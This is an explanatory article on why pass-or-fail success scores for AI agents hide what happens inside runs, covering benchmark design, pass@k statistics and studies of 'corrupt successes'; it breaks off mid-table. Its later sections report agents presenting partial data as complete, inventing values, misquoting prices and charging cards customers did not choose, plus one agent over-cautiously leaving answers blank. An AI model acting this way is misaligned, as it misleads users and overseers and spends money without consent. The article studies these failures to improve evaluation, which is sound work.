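# Why task success scores miss much of what AI agents do

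## How an agent's run becomes a success score

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It calls a tool, such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's order database, and uses the result to choose the next call. Companies use agents to fix software and answer customers, and researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Most of these benchmarks score only whether the agent finished the task.

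### What a run consists of

Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a refund. The shop's agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check that the order is eligible, issue the refund and reply. Each step is an action that produces an observation, such as the order record or the text of the policy.

He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, write this loop down for an agent that operates real websites. At step t the model receives a context made up of everything so far:

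c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t, I)

Each o is an observation, each a is an action, and I is the user's instruction. The model M produces the next action, a_t = M(c_t). The environment E (for WebVoyager, the browser and the live web) executes it and returns a new observation, o_{t+1} = E(o_t, a_t). The loop ends when the model gives its answer or reaches a step limit, which He and colleagues set at 15.

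A run is the full, ordered record of one attempt at a task. Many papers call it a trajectory. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls it a transcript and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked" in the transcript, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. The guide also points out that a score measures the model together with the software that feeds it inputs and executes its tool calls.

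### Four kinds of success check

A success check is the procedure that turns a run into a pass or a fail. Four kinds are common.

Coding benchmarks use unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of a codebase's behaviour. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 problems that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects had already fixed, along with the tests that accompanied the fixes. The model gets the bug report or feature request and the code as it stood before the fix, and produces a patch. For every problem, at least one test failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 further tests check that older functions still work. The model succeeds only if its patch applies and every test passes. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks one older function therefore scores zero, the same as a patch that does nothing.

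When an agent's job is to change records, the check can compare database states. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) puts agents in customer service for a shop and an airline, with a second language model playing the customer. Each task comes with a list, hidden from the agent, of the changes that correct handling makes to the database. A run scores 1 if the final database is identical to the one those changes produce and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of those is possible, she wants whichever saves more, and she wants to know both savings. A run passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can look up anything in any order and phrase its replies as it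 likes.

Research questions suit answer matching. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions, each with a single short answer. One is how many patients a particular acne trial enrolled, according to the US National Institutes of Health website, and the stored answer is 90. An agent may need to search, open several pages and do some arithmetic, but a program compares only its final answer with the stored one, after removing formatting differences. Mialon and colleagues list this as a limitation, but they saw no simple way to grade the different paths that can lead to the right answer.

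Some tasks have no fixed answer to check against. Flight prices change, and a summary can be worded correctly in many ways. Only 22.3% of the 643 tasks that He and colleagues wrote for WebVoyager had answers that they could list in full and expected to stay valid for a while. So they used a model judge, a language model prompted to grade the run. They gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, the task, the agent's response and the last few screenshots, and asked it whether the agent had completed the task. On a subset of 300 tasks, its verdict matched the human verdict 75.3% of the time when it was given one screenshot and 85.3% when it was given all of them. The second figure corresponds to a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The human annotators' agreement with each other had about the same kappa before they discussed their verdicts. GPT-4V dates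 from 2023, and newer judges may do better or worse on newer agents.

Unlike the other scoring methods, the model judge can read the middle of the run, and it is more accurate when it does. But it still outputs a single verdict on whether the task was completed. He et al. count a run as a success whether or not its steps were sensible.

There are good reasons to grade results this way. The obvious alternative is to write down a correct sequence of steps and mark the agent on how closely it follows. Mind2Web, an earlier web benchmark, did this, and He and colleagues object that such a sequence reflects only one of the many plans that would work. An outcome check leaves the route open: a SWE-bench patch can look nothing like the developers' own and still pass. Comparing two databases is also fast, and it takes noisy human opinion out of the scoring. And a single number makes progress easy to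 follow. GPT-4 with plugins scored 15% on GAIA in 2023, and the best agent in a table from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reached 64.8%. (The leaderboard used only GAIA's 165 public validation questions, so the comparison is rough.)

### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

The success rate is the share of tasks, or of runs, that pass the check. This is what most people mean by an agent's score.

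Language models produce output by random sampling, so the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Two further measures account for this variation. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task passes. pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k pass. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work like customer service, where every customer needs the right result. pass@k suits work like coding, where the user can test several solutions and discard the ones that fail.

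To estimate either measure, run the agent n times on each task, with n at least k, and count the passes, c. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Then C(c, k) of those choices contain only passes, and C(n−c, k) contain only failures. This gives

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose an agent passes a task in 4 of 5 attempts and k is 2. Of the C(5, 2) = 10 pairs of attempts, C(4, 2) = 6 contain two passes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one pass, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1.

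If the true chance of a pass is p, any two separate attempts both pass with probability p², so the share of pairs in which both pass equals p² on average. Squaring the observed rate instead, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, produces too high a figure on average, because random variation in the observed rate raises the average of its square. For pass@k, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that using the observed rate in place of p consistently gives too low a figure.

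The gap between pass@k and pass^k widens quickly as k grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of 50 passes in 200 attempts, where pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.94. For the same counts, pass^10 is less than one in a million.

pass^k also depends on how an agent's failures spread across tasks, which the success rate does not. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, on their retail tasks, its success rate was about 61% and its pass^8 about 25%. Had every task carried the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have come out near 2%. The gap means that the agent passed some tasks almost every time and others rarely. That is useful to know, but all of it comes from the pattern of passes and fails. However many attempts the evaluator makes, nothing from inside a run enters the calculation.

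### The complaint about success scores

*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for building measures from people's comments on agent runs, opens by objecting that task success metrics are "coarse, rely on manual design from experts, and fail to reward intermediate emergent behaviors". The same sentence appears in the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference (Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It makes three criticisms, and each needs its own evidence.

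The scores are coarse by construction, because each run yields one bit whether it takes 15 steps or 200. Averaging over many tasks gives a finer score for the agent but adds no information about any single run. Given enough tasks, one bit per run may be enough to choose between two agents. But Zhu and colleagues are worried about diagnosis, where someone needs to know which behaviour is holding the agent back.

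The criticism about expert design is about labour, because somebody has to write each check, usually for a single task. Yao and colleagues drafted each customer's instructions, ran an agent on them, read the run and revised the instructions, repeating this until they were confident that only one final database was possible. Some of this work doesn't take much expertise, since GAIA's questions rarely call for specialist knowledge. The criticism also applies less to a model judge, because one prompt can serve hundreds of tasks.

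Zhu and colleagues' remaining criticism is that success scores don't reward intermediate emergent behaviour. "Intermediate" covers anything the agent does between receiving the task and reaching the final state that the check examines. They use "reward" to mean both points in an evaluation and the signal that developers use to train an agent. They also distinguish goal-oriented evaluation, which assesses whether the agent fulfilled the task, from behaviour evaluation, which assesses how it went about it. An evaluator can do either at every step or only at the end, so scoring a run step by step on its progress towards the goal is still goal-oriented.

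Emergent behaviour here means behaviour that appears during runs and that nobody specified in the task or the check, although "emergent" has a better-known meaning in AI. Zhu and colleagues use the word for new behaviours and new ways of failing that appear as an agent improves. Some emergent behaviour is good. Mialon and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 with plugins would backtrack or rewrite a search query when a result was unsatisfactory, which no GAIA question calls for and GAIA's scoring doesn't reward. Zhu and colleagues saw a bad example when they improved an agent over several rounds for Baba-Is-AI, a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules. The agent wandered at random at first. Later it headed for particular objectives and got stuck in loops on the way, a kind of failure that appears only once an agent is pursuing an objective.

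The better-known meaning of "emergent" concerns model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. Researchers dispute whether such abilities really appear suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that the jumps may come from all-or-nothing metrics such as exact match, while smoother measures of the same models improve gradually. For example, if a task has six independent steps and a model's reliability on each rises from 70% to 95%, its chance of completing all six rises from about 12% to about 74%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability that looks sudden only on a pass-or-fail metric should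 count as emergent. The AutoLibra complaint does not depend on that dispute, because it is about what agents do within runs, whatever the size of the model.

### Four runs of the refund task

The shop could score its agent in the style of τ-bench, by comparing the final database with the one a correct refund would leave. Here are four possible runs of a task in which the customer is eligible for the refund.

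| Run | What the agent does | Refund in the final database | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | All six steps | Correct amount | 1 |
| B | Every step except the eligibility check | Correct amount | 1 |
| C | The first four steps, all correctly, then stops | None | 0 |
| D | Nothing | None | 0 |

Verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the policy and checking eligibility all leave the database unchanged, so runs A and B end in the same state, as do runs C and D. Any check that depends only on the final database must give A and B the same score, and likewise C and D.

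Repeating the task does not show how attempts with the same result differ. If A, B, C and D were four attempts by one agent at the same task, its success rate would be 50%, its pass@2 would be 5/6 and its pass^2 would be 1/6. All three numbers would stay the same if B were identical to A and C were identical to D.

Run B passes partly by luck. If the customer had been ineligible, the same omission would have led to a wrong refund and a score of 0, so a benchmark that includes such customers has some chance of catching the habit. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score on τ-bench may be necessary but not sufficient for a good run, since an agent might issue a return without first getting the confirmation that the shop's policy requires.

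The shop could write a stricter check. Anthropic sketches one for a very similar refund task. It adds a model's grade of the conversation and requires the agent to make tool calls that verify the customer's identity, process the refund, and send a confirmation. Run B makes all three calls, and the eligibility check is not among the required ones.

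## What a pass-or-fail score leaves out

Runs A and B of the refund task both score 1, but the agent checks that the customer is eligible only in run A. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give a similar example of two failures. A coding agent that makes a minor syntax error and one that deletes an entire branch of the code repository both score 0.

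A success check scores only the end state of a run, so two runs that reach the same end state get the same score, even if the agent acted differently in each. A larger benchmark or a better statistic can't recover that difference, because the scores don't record it. The evaluator has to extend the check beyond the end state, or keep the full runs and examine them separately.

### How much one result can convey

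Information theory puts a number on what a score can carry. If an agent passes with probability p, the entropy of its result is

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p)

If p is the success rate, H(p) is the average number of bits that a pass-or-fail result conveys to someone who already knows p. It is also the most that the result can convey, on average, about anything else in the run. H(p) peaks at 1 bit when p is 50%. When p is 5%, H(p) is about 0.29 bits, because a pass conveys 4.3 bits but is rare, and a failure conveys only 0.07 bits.

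Repeated attempts at the same task often provide less information than this. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. When an agent attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted if the attempts were independent. An evaluator who has seen the first result can therefore usually guess the rest.

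Kirgis and colleagues describe agent runs with thousands of actions and millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Even if each of 1,000 actions were only a choice between two equally likely options, the record would contain 1,000 bits of information, and a pass-or-fail score would keep at most one bit.

A score leaves out something important if somebody's decision depends on a difference between runs with the same score. This can't be determined from the ratio alone, because most of the 1,000 bits would record things like whether the agent opened the order before the policy, or which of two greetings it used. A shop that only wants to know which of two agents leaves more correct refunds in the database needs nothing beyond the scores. But if it wants to know whether an agent checks eligibility, it needs one bit per run that the score leaves out.

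### How small errors compound

Developers face such a decision whenever they try to find out why an agent fails. Suppose an agent gets each of a task's n steps right independently with probability p, and one mistake ruins the run. The agent then succeeds with probability p^n. Using the same assumptions, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a task can be ln s / ln p steps long, rounded up, before the success rate drops below a level s.

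| Reliability per step | Success on 20 steps | Steps at which success drops below 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 69 |

An agent that improves from 0.80 to 0.90 per step halves its errors and gains 11 points on the 20-step task. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 gains 46 points. All-or-nothing scores therefore hide a lot of progress among weak agents and magnify it among strong ones. Sinha and colleagues see this magnification as a reason to test on long tasks, because gains that look negligible on short tests can greatly increase the length of the tasks an agent can finish.

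The score also doesn't help a developer find an agent's weak point. An agent that is 90% reliable on each of a task's 20 steps succeeds about 12% of the time. So does an agent that never fails on 19 of the steps and gets the other one right 12% of the time. Perfecting that one step would raise the second agent's success rate to 100%, while perfecting any one step would raise the first agent's to only about 14%.

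### What changes when agents can recover

Real agents can notice a mistake and undo it. If an agent repairs a mistake with probability r before it does lasting harm, the effective reliability of a step becomes p + (1−p)r. With p = 0.90 and r = 0.5, this is 0.95, and success on 20 steps rises from 12% to 36%. With r = 0.9, it is 0.99, and success rises to 82%. An agent with p = 0.99 that never repairs its mistakes also reaches 82%. The shop may still prefer the agent that makes fewer mistakes, since an agent cannot take back a message containing another customer's details.

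Some researchers have tried to infer from success scores alone whether agents recover from mistakes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. On this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. In 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate because Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the failure rate seemed to decline as a task went on.

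Zhao shows that such a curve can't establish a decline. Suppose that every task has a constant failure rate, but that some tasks are harder than others. The long tasks that the agent passes are mostly easy ones, so the average failure rate seems to decline with length, even though it declines within no single task. (Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.)

Zhao addresses this with repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a 30-minute task carry the same total risk as one run of a 60-minute task, so the chance that both short runs pass should equal the success rate on 60-minute tasks. If the failure rate declines within a task, both short runs pass less often than that, because each has to get through the risky beginning. If it rises, they pass more often. The comparison assumes, among other things, that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty.

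Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no declining rate. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the evidence pointed to a rising rate. The newer release gave the same result for the strongest models, but not when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed with human workers. A rising rate could mean that errors compound, or that the difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs. Zhao concludes that only experiments on the same task at several lengths could distinguish between these explanations.

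Sinha and colleagues scored every step and got a clearer answer, though only for one artificial task. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number. On each turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its attempts.

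Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, so the assumption of a constant p was wrong. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The model made more errors at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, and using a larger model did not fix this. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Checking only the final total would have shown that the runs failed, but not this pattern of errors.

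That experiment counted any mistake as a failure of the task, so it did not measure recovery. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) looked for recovery by reading a sample of failed runs in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper behind the data that Ord used. They found that a newer model was markedly better than a 2023 version of GPT-4 at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating actions that had not worked.

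### Steady progress that looks sudden

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses the same arithmetic to argue that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. The paper studies language models that answer questions, not agents, and its "steps" are tokens. If a model gets each of an answer's L tokens right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability about p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1−p), which falls in a straight line as p rises.

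"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four sizes of GPT-3 on arithmetic. The ability to add and multiply seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models when answers were scored by exact match, but the same answers improved smoothly with model size when scored by the number of wrong tokens. The small models had scored zero partly because the test sets were small. With more test problems, every model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and one that gives credit only if the model rates the correct option highest.

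The share of passes can jump while a continuous score Z rises smoothly, even when success isn't a product of many steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form, in which a benchmark reports only whether Z exceeds a threshold τ. A coding benchmark that requires every unit test to pass sets such a threshold.

Later work has found jumps that remain when the metric changes. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tracked models' performance on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions during training. Performance began to improve only once the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, fell below a certain value. This tipping point appeared in accuracy and in two continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts Schaeffer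 and colleagues' warning about thresholds but still reports abrupt changes in continuous measures. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not others. Schaeffer and colleagues had said they were not claiming that real jumps are impossible.

A sudden rise in an agent's success rate could reflect steady improvement in the steps or a real change in what the agent can do. The evaluator must measure the steps to find out which.

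### How many runs a comparison needs

An evaluator who only wants to know which agent is better still pays for the coarseness of the score. To detect a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each agent needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs. For 50% against 55%, this is about 1,560 runs per agent. With one run on each of GAIA's 466 questions, the same test could reliably detect only a gap of about 9 points. Schaeffer and colleagues give a similar warning: whoever prefers an all-or-nothing metric may need a lot of data.

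An evaluator can reduce the number of tasks needed using only the pass-or-fail scores. If both agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task, which removes the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others. If the two agents' results have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, the number of tasks needed halves to about 780.

A finer measure reduces the number further if it widens the gap between the agents relative to the random variation in their scores. Suppose an evaluator grades all 20 steps in the earlier example and scores each run by its share of correct steps.

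| Agents compared | Runs per agent, pass or fail | Runs per agent, share of steps correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rates of 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 1,130 |
| Step reliability of 0.80 and 0.82 (success rates of 1.2% and 1.9%) | 4,330 | 300 |

The saving is modest when the agents pass about half the time and very large when they almost always fail. These figures are a best case because they assume that the steps are independent and that the evaluator grades each one correctly, including those after a mistake. Real partial-credit schemes, such as scores for the share of subgoals reached, have to approximate this grading.

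A more detailed score helps only if the added detail depends on how well the agent worked. If every run gets half a point for a step that no agent ever fails, the gap between the agents' scores halves, but so does the random variation, and the evaluator needs as many runs as before. If a model judge adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each pass-or-fail score of the agents at 50% and 55%, the variance doubles, and so does the number of runs needed, to about 3,130.

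### How many benchmarks look past the outcome

*AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) examines what fifteen agent benchmarks measure besides task success. It scores each benchmark from 0 to 2 on six aspects of behaviour. A 2 means the benchmark directly scores or annotates the aspect. A 1 means its tasks call for the behaviour but it doesn't measure that behaviour separately, and a 0 means it neither tests nor reports it. One aspect, "control decisions", covers whether the agent chooses to act, ask the user, refuse, stop, get confirmation or recover from a failure. Another, "trajectory quality", covers whether the sequence of actions was sound and where it went wrong.

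| Aspect | Benchmarks marked 2 | Marked 1 | Marked 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool use | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Security | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Trajectory quality | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| Control decisions | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Memory and state | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Efficiency | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Eleven of the fifteen benchmarks require agents to take long sequences of actions but don't score those sequences separately. The three rated 2 for trajectory quality are collections of annotated runs, built for diagnosing or judging what agents do along the way.

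Two authors assigned the marks, and no independent annotators repeated the exercise. Even a benchmark that gets a 2 in a category can miss failures there. τ-bench gets a 2 for control decisions because it tests how agents deal with users and company policy, but run B would still pass despite skipping a policy check.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the totals. Mazaheri and Mazaheri list fifteen benchmarks in their main text, but three of them, OSWorld-Human, WebVoyager and Ask-or-Assume?, are missing from their table of marks, which has three others instead. This matters most for efficiency, because OSWorld-Human is designed to measure it. It re-analyses runs from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, and under its strict standard for the number of steps, a score of 42.5% drops to 17.4%. If the table had included OSWorld-Human, the claim that no benchmark scores efficiency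 directly would have been hard to maintain. The audit therefore supports a claim about these benchmarks' designs, but it can't show what share of all benchmarks have the gap or how often a passing score hides a bad run.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri also ran a small study that suggests why the gap is hard to fill. They had eight language models diagnose what went wrong, if anything, in 400 short synthetic runs. When the models picked from a list of failure types, they matched the intended label 69% to 95% of the time. When they described the failure in their own words, and a program with a model as backup matched the description to a label, agreement dropped to between 54% and 62%. Some of that drop may come from the matching. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all the runs and the intended labels, and no human checked even a sample.

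## Rule-breaking in runs that pass, good work in runs that fail

An agent that skips the eligibility check, as in run B of the refund task, gets the full score whenever the customer is eligible. To find out how often real passes look like this, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, read runs from τ-bench, the customer service benchmark that scores a run mainly by its final database. They call a run a corrupt success if it reaches the correct end state but breaks a rule or misinforms the customer. Depending on the model, 27% to 78% of passes were corrupt.

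### Four axes and four consistency checks

The Procedure-Aware Evaluation method sorts an agent's actions into reads (such as looking up an order), writes (changing the database) and communications (messaging the customer). Comparing final databases covers only the writes.

The method scores each run on four axes:

- Utility is the benchmark's own success score.
- Efficiency covers turns, time, tokens and tool calls, and whether any of the calls were redundant.
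- Interaction quality covers how much the customer had to write and how long the agent's messages were. It also covers whether the agent kept a professional tone, respected the customer's stated wishes, answered direct questions, used the right account and protected personal data.
- Procedural integrity covers whether the agent followed the rules and told the customer the truth.

The integrity axis has four consistency checks, each comparing two parts of the record. The violations below are invented for the refund task.

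| Check | What it compares | A violation in the refund task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions and the policy | It issues the refund without checking eligibility |
| Policy faithfulness | The agent's statements about the policy and the policy's text | It tells the customer that returns close after 10 days, when the policy allows 30 |
| Execution consistency | What the agent claims to have done and its tool calls | It announces a refund that it never issued |
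| Data faithfulness | The facts the agent gives the customer and the tools' results | It quotes an order total of $40, when the record has $60 |

To decide whether a pass is corrupt, Cao and colleagues multiply the success score U by six yes-or-no conditions:

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

The first four conditions are the consistency checks, in the order of the table. I_intent is 1 if the agent respected the customer's wishes, and I_qf is 1 if it answered every direct question or explained why it could not. A single 0 makes the product 0. Cao and colleagues call this a gate. It prevents an agent from making up for an unauthorised charge by being quick and polite, as it could under a weighted average. They left tone, account accuracy and privacy out of the product because all three models they tested had perfect scores on them.

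### How many passes were corrupt

Three models from 2025, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, each attempted every τ-bench retail and airline task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. Programs counted the turns, tokens and tool calls. GPT-5 handled everything that needed judgement. It read the full transcript along with the policy and the task's stored answer, and marked the turn where each violation occurred.

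| Model and domain | Success rate | Gated success rate | Corrupt share of passes | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Kimi, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Mistral, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
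| Mistral, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

In retail, Mistral has a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi but a lower gated one, so a shop choosing between them would pick a different model depending on which score it used. In the airline domain, Kimi scores higher on both.

GPT-5's pass^4 in retail falls from 0.58 to 0.24 when only clean passes count, so on more than half of the tasks it passed every time, at least one pass was corrupt. But at least one of its four attempts was a clean pass on 87% of retail tasks, so its problem was mostly consistency. Mistral had a clean pass on only 36% of retail tasks.

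Results on the other axes were poor predictors of this. Mistral answered the customer's direct questions in 99% of its airline runs, but the facts it gave matched the tools' results in only 45%. GPT-5 was by far the slowest model, taking two minutes or more per task while the others took less than one, but it followed policy best.

Some of the corrupt passes would have cost a customer money. In one, Mistral told a passenger that an upgrade would cost $69 and, once he agreed, charged his gift card $209. The run passed because the upgraded booking matched the stored answer. In another corrupt pass, Kimi rebooked a traveller on the correct flight but told him that it left at 5 p.m., when the record showed 11 p.m.

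Other runs passed because the right outcome was to change nothing. A customer falsely claimed Gold membership and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but handed her over to human staff with a note describing her as a Gold member. The database was unchanged, so the run passed. In another run, Mistral promised to cancel a customer's ticket, which the policy did not allow. That run also passed because the simulated customer ended the conversation before Mistral could act.

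In Cao and colleagues' results, corrupt successes outnumbered ordinary failures only for Mistral in retail, at 52% of runs compared with 32%. The two were equal at 21% for GPT-5 in retail, and ordinary failures were more common in the other four rows of the table. The figures therefore support the paper's conclusion that corrupt success is the dominant way agents fail only for Mistral in retail.

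### How far to trust the corrupt-success figures

GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own. To check its verdicts, the researchers read all 131 airline passes that it had called corrupt. They agreed with it on 30 of 32 for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi and 60 of 63 for Mistral, a precision of 93.8% to 95.2%. Removing the false alarms would lower GPT-5's airline figure from about 27% to 25%. A random check of 150 individual verdicts on errors that a program could not confirm found 89.3% of them correct.

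The similar precision across models suggests that the judge wasn't reporting false violations in its rivals' runs. But precision doesn't measure missed violations. If GPT-5 tends to overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes, its measured share of corrupt passes is too low and its measured lead over the other models is too large.

Cao and colleagues name three limits of the method. The two policy checks need a written policy, and even with one, they miss the unwritten norms that an experienced employee would follow. The method also cannot detect faulty reasoning that leads to correct actions and statements. Finally, the gate treats all violations as equally serious, so an agent that forgets to mention an exception to a rule gets the same 0 as one that charges three times the agreed price.

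The equal treatment matters more when there are more conditions, because small failure rates compound across conditions as they do across the steps of a task. The corrupt share therefore depends partly on how many conditions the evaluator includes. It also comes from one benchmark, with long written policies and simulated customers, so it is not an estimate for agents in general.

### The gate applied to the four refund runs

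Run A keeps its score of 1. Run B breaks the policy, so I_pc is 0 and its gated score is 0. Runs C and D never issue the refund, so U is 0 and their gated scores are 0 whether or not they meet the conditions.

| Run | What the agent does | Success score | Gated score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | All six steps | 1 | 1 |
| B | Every step except the eligibility check | 1 | 0 |
| C | The first four steps, all correctly, then stops | 0 | 0 |
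| D | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The gate exposes run B, but it no longer separates B from C and D. A shop would want to tell the three runs apart, because the customer in run B was entitled to the refund and got it, while the customers in C and D got nothing. Run C also did two thirds of the work correctly.

Dropping U from the product would not help, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rule, makes no false statement and claims no action it didn't take. Run D therefore passes all four consistency checks, as do A and C. Cao and colleagues need the success score to detect idleness and the conditions to detect misconduct, but the product shows only whether a run had neither problem.

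The gated score still records only a pass or a fail for each run. Across these four runs it carries slightly less information than the plain score, because it passes one run in four (an entropy of 0.81 bits per run) and the plain score passes two (1 bit). To tell B, C and D apart, the shop has to keep the separate verdicts that are multiplied to get the gated score.

### Guesses, shortcuts and wrong credit cards

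Customer service has a written policy to check against. The researchers behind the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* looked for hidden behaviour more widely, in a project covering 21,730 runs by 9 models on 9 benchmarks. The models came out between December 2024 and August 2025, and the strongest were GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most of the frequencies come from 1,634 runs on three benchmarks, which GPT-5 searched for particular kinds of behaviour:

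- AssistantBench asks questions that require searching the live web.
- SciCode asks for programs that carry out scientific calculations.
- CORE-Bench Hard asks the agent to reproduce the results of published papers from their code.

AssistantBench instructs agents not to guess, but GPT-5 flagged 45% of the successful runs for submitting an answer without finding all the evidence for it. Human readers agreed with 87% of the flags in a sample of 49 flagged runs. If that rate also holds among successes, about 39% of successful runs relied partly on a guess. Asked about ten years of snowfall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found data for only some of the years but presented the result as covering all ten. When a review website blocked o4-mini, the agent answered from what it called external knowledge.

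The score penalised caution. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but left the answer blank because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient. An agent that followed the instruction strictly could score lower than one that ignored it.

Looking up the benchmark's answers was rarer. The researchers found eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent came across the stored answer, either in a paper or in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In two of the three cases they excerpt, the agent carried on without using the answer. In the third, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised that the page was a dataset for testing AI systems, noted that it now had a definitive answer, and planned a search to confirm it. The eight cases show that the answers had leaked, but not that the agent copied the answer each time.

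On the other two benchmarks, some agents submitted something that looked like a result without doing the work. One was supposed to run a simulation and report which of several scheduling programs used the most energy. It couldn't get the simulation to run, so it named the program it thought would typically use the most. DeepSeek V3 ran into errors in a paper's script and wrote invented values into the file. On SciCode, Gemini 2.0 Flash was asked to compute a grid of numbers and returned a grid of zeros. The leaderboard paper gives these as examples but doesn't say how common they were.

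In one of τ-bench's airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 bought a ticket with a card that the customer had not chosen and could not reverse the payment. In another run, the same model with extended reasoning charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Both cases come from an agent setup that the researchers dropped from their results because some of the examples in its prompt were tasks from the test. The cases show that the models can make such mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

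Charging the wrong card changes the booking record, so τ-bench's database comparison should give such a run 0. An agent that declines to book anything also gets 0, even though the customer loses no money. Cao and colleagues found the opposite problem in two runs that passed. In both, Kimi tried to send a refund to a travel certificate, as the customer had asked. The system rejected this, and Kimi switched to the customer's gift card without asking. The runs passed because the stored answer happened to name the gift card.

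### Useful work that the score does not show

Agents often did something sensible in runs that failed. The leaderboard's researchers compared how often runs succeeded when agents checked their own results before submitting them and when they didn't.

| Benchmark | What counted as checking | Success with a check | Success without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AssistantBench | Confirming key results with a second source | 77% | 55% |
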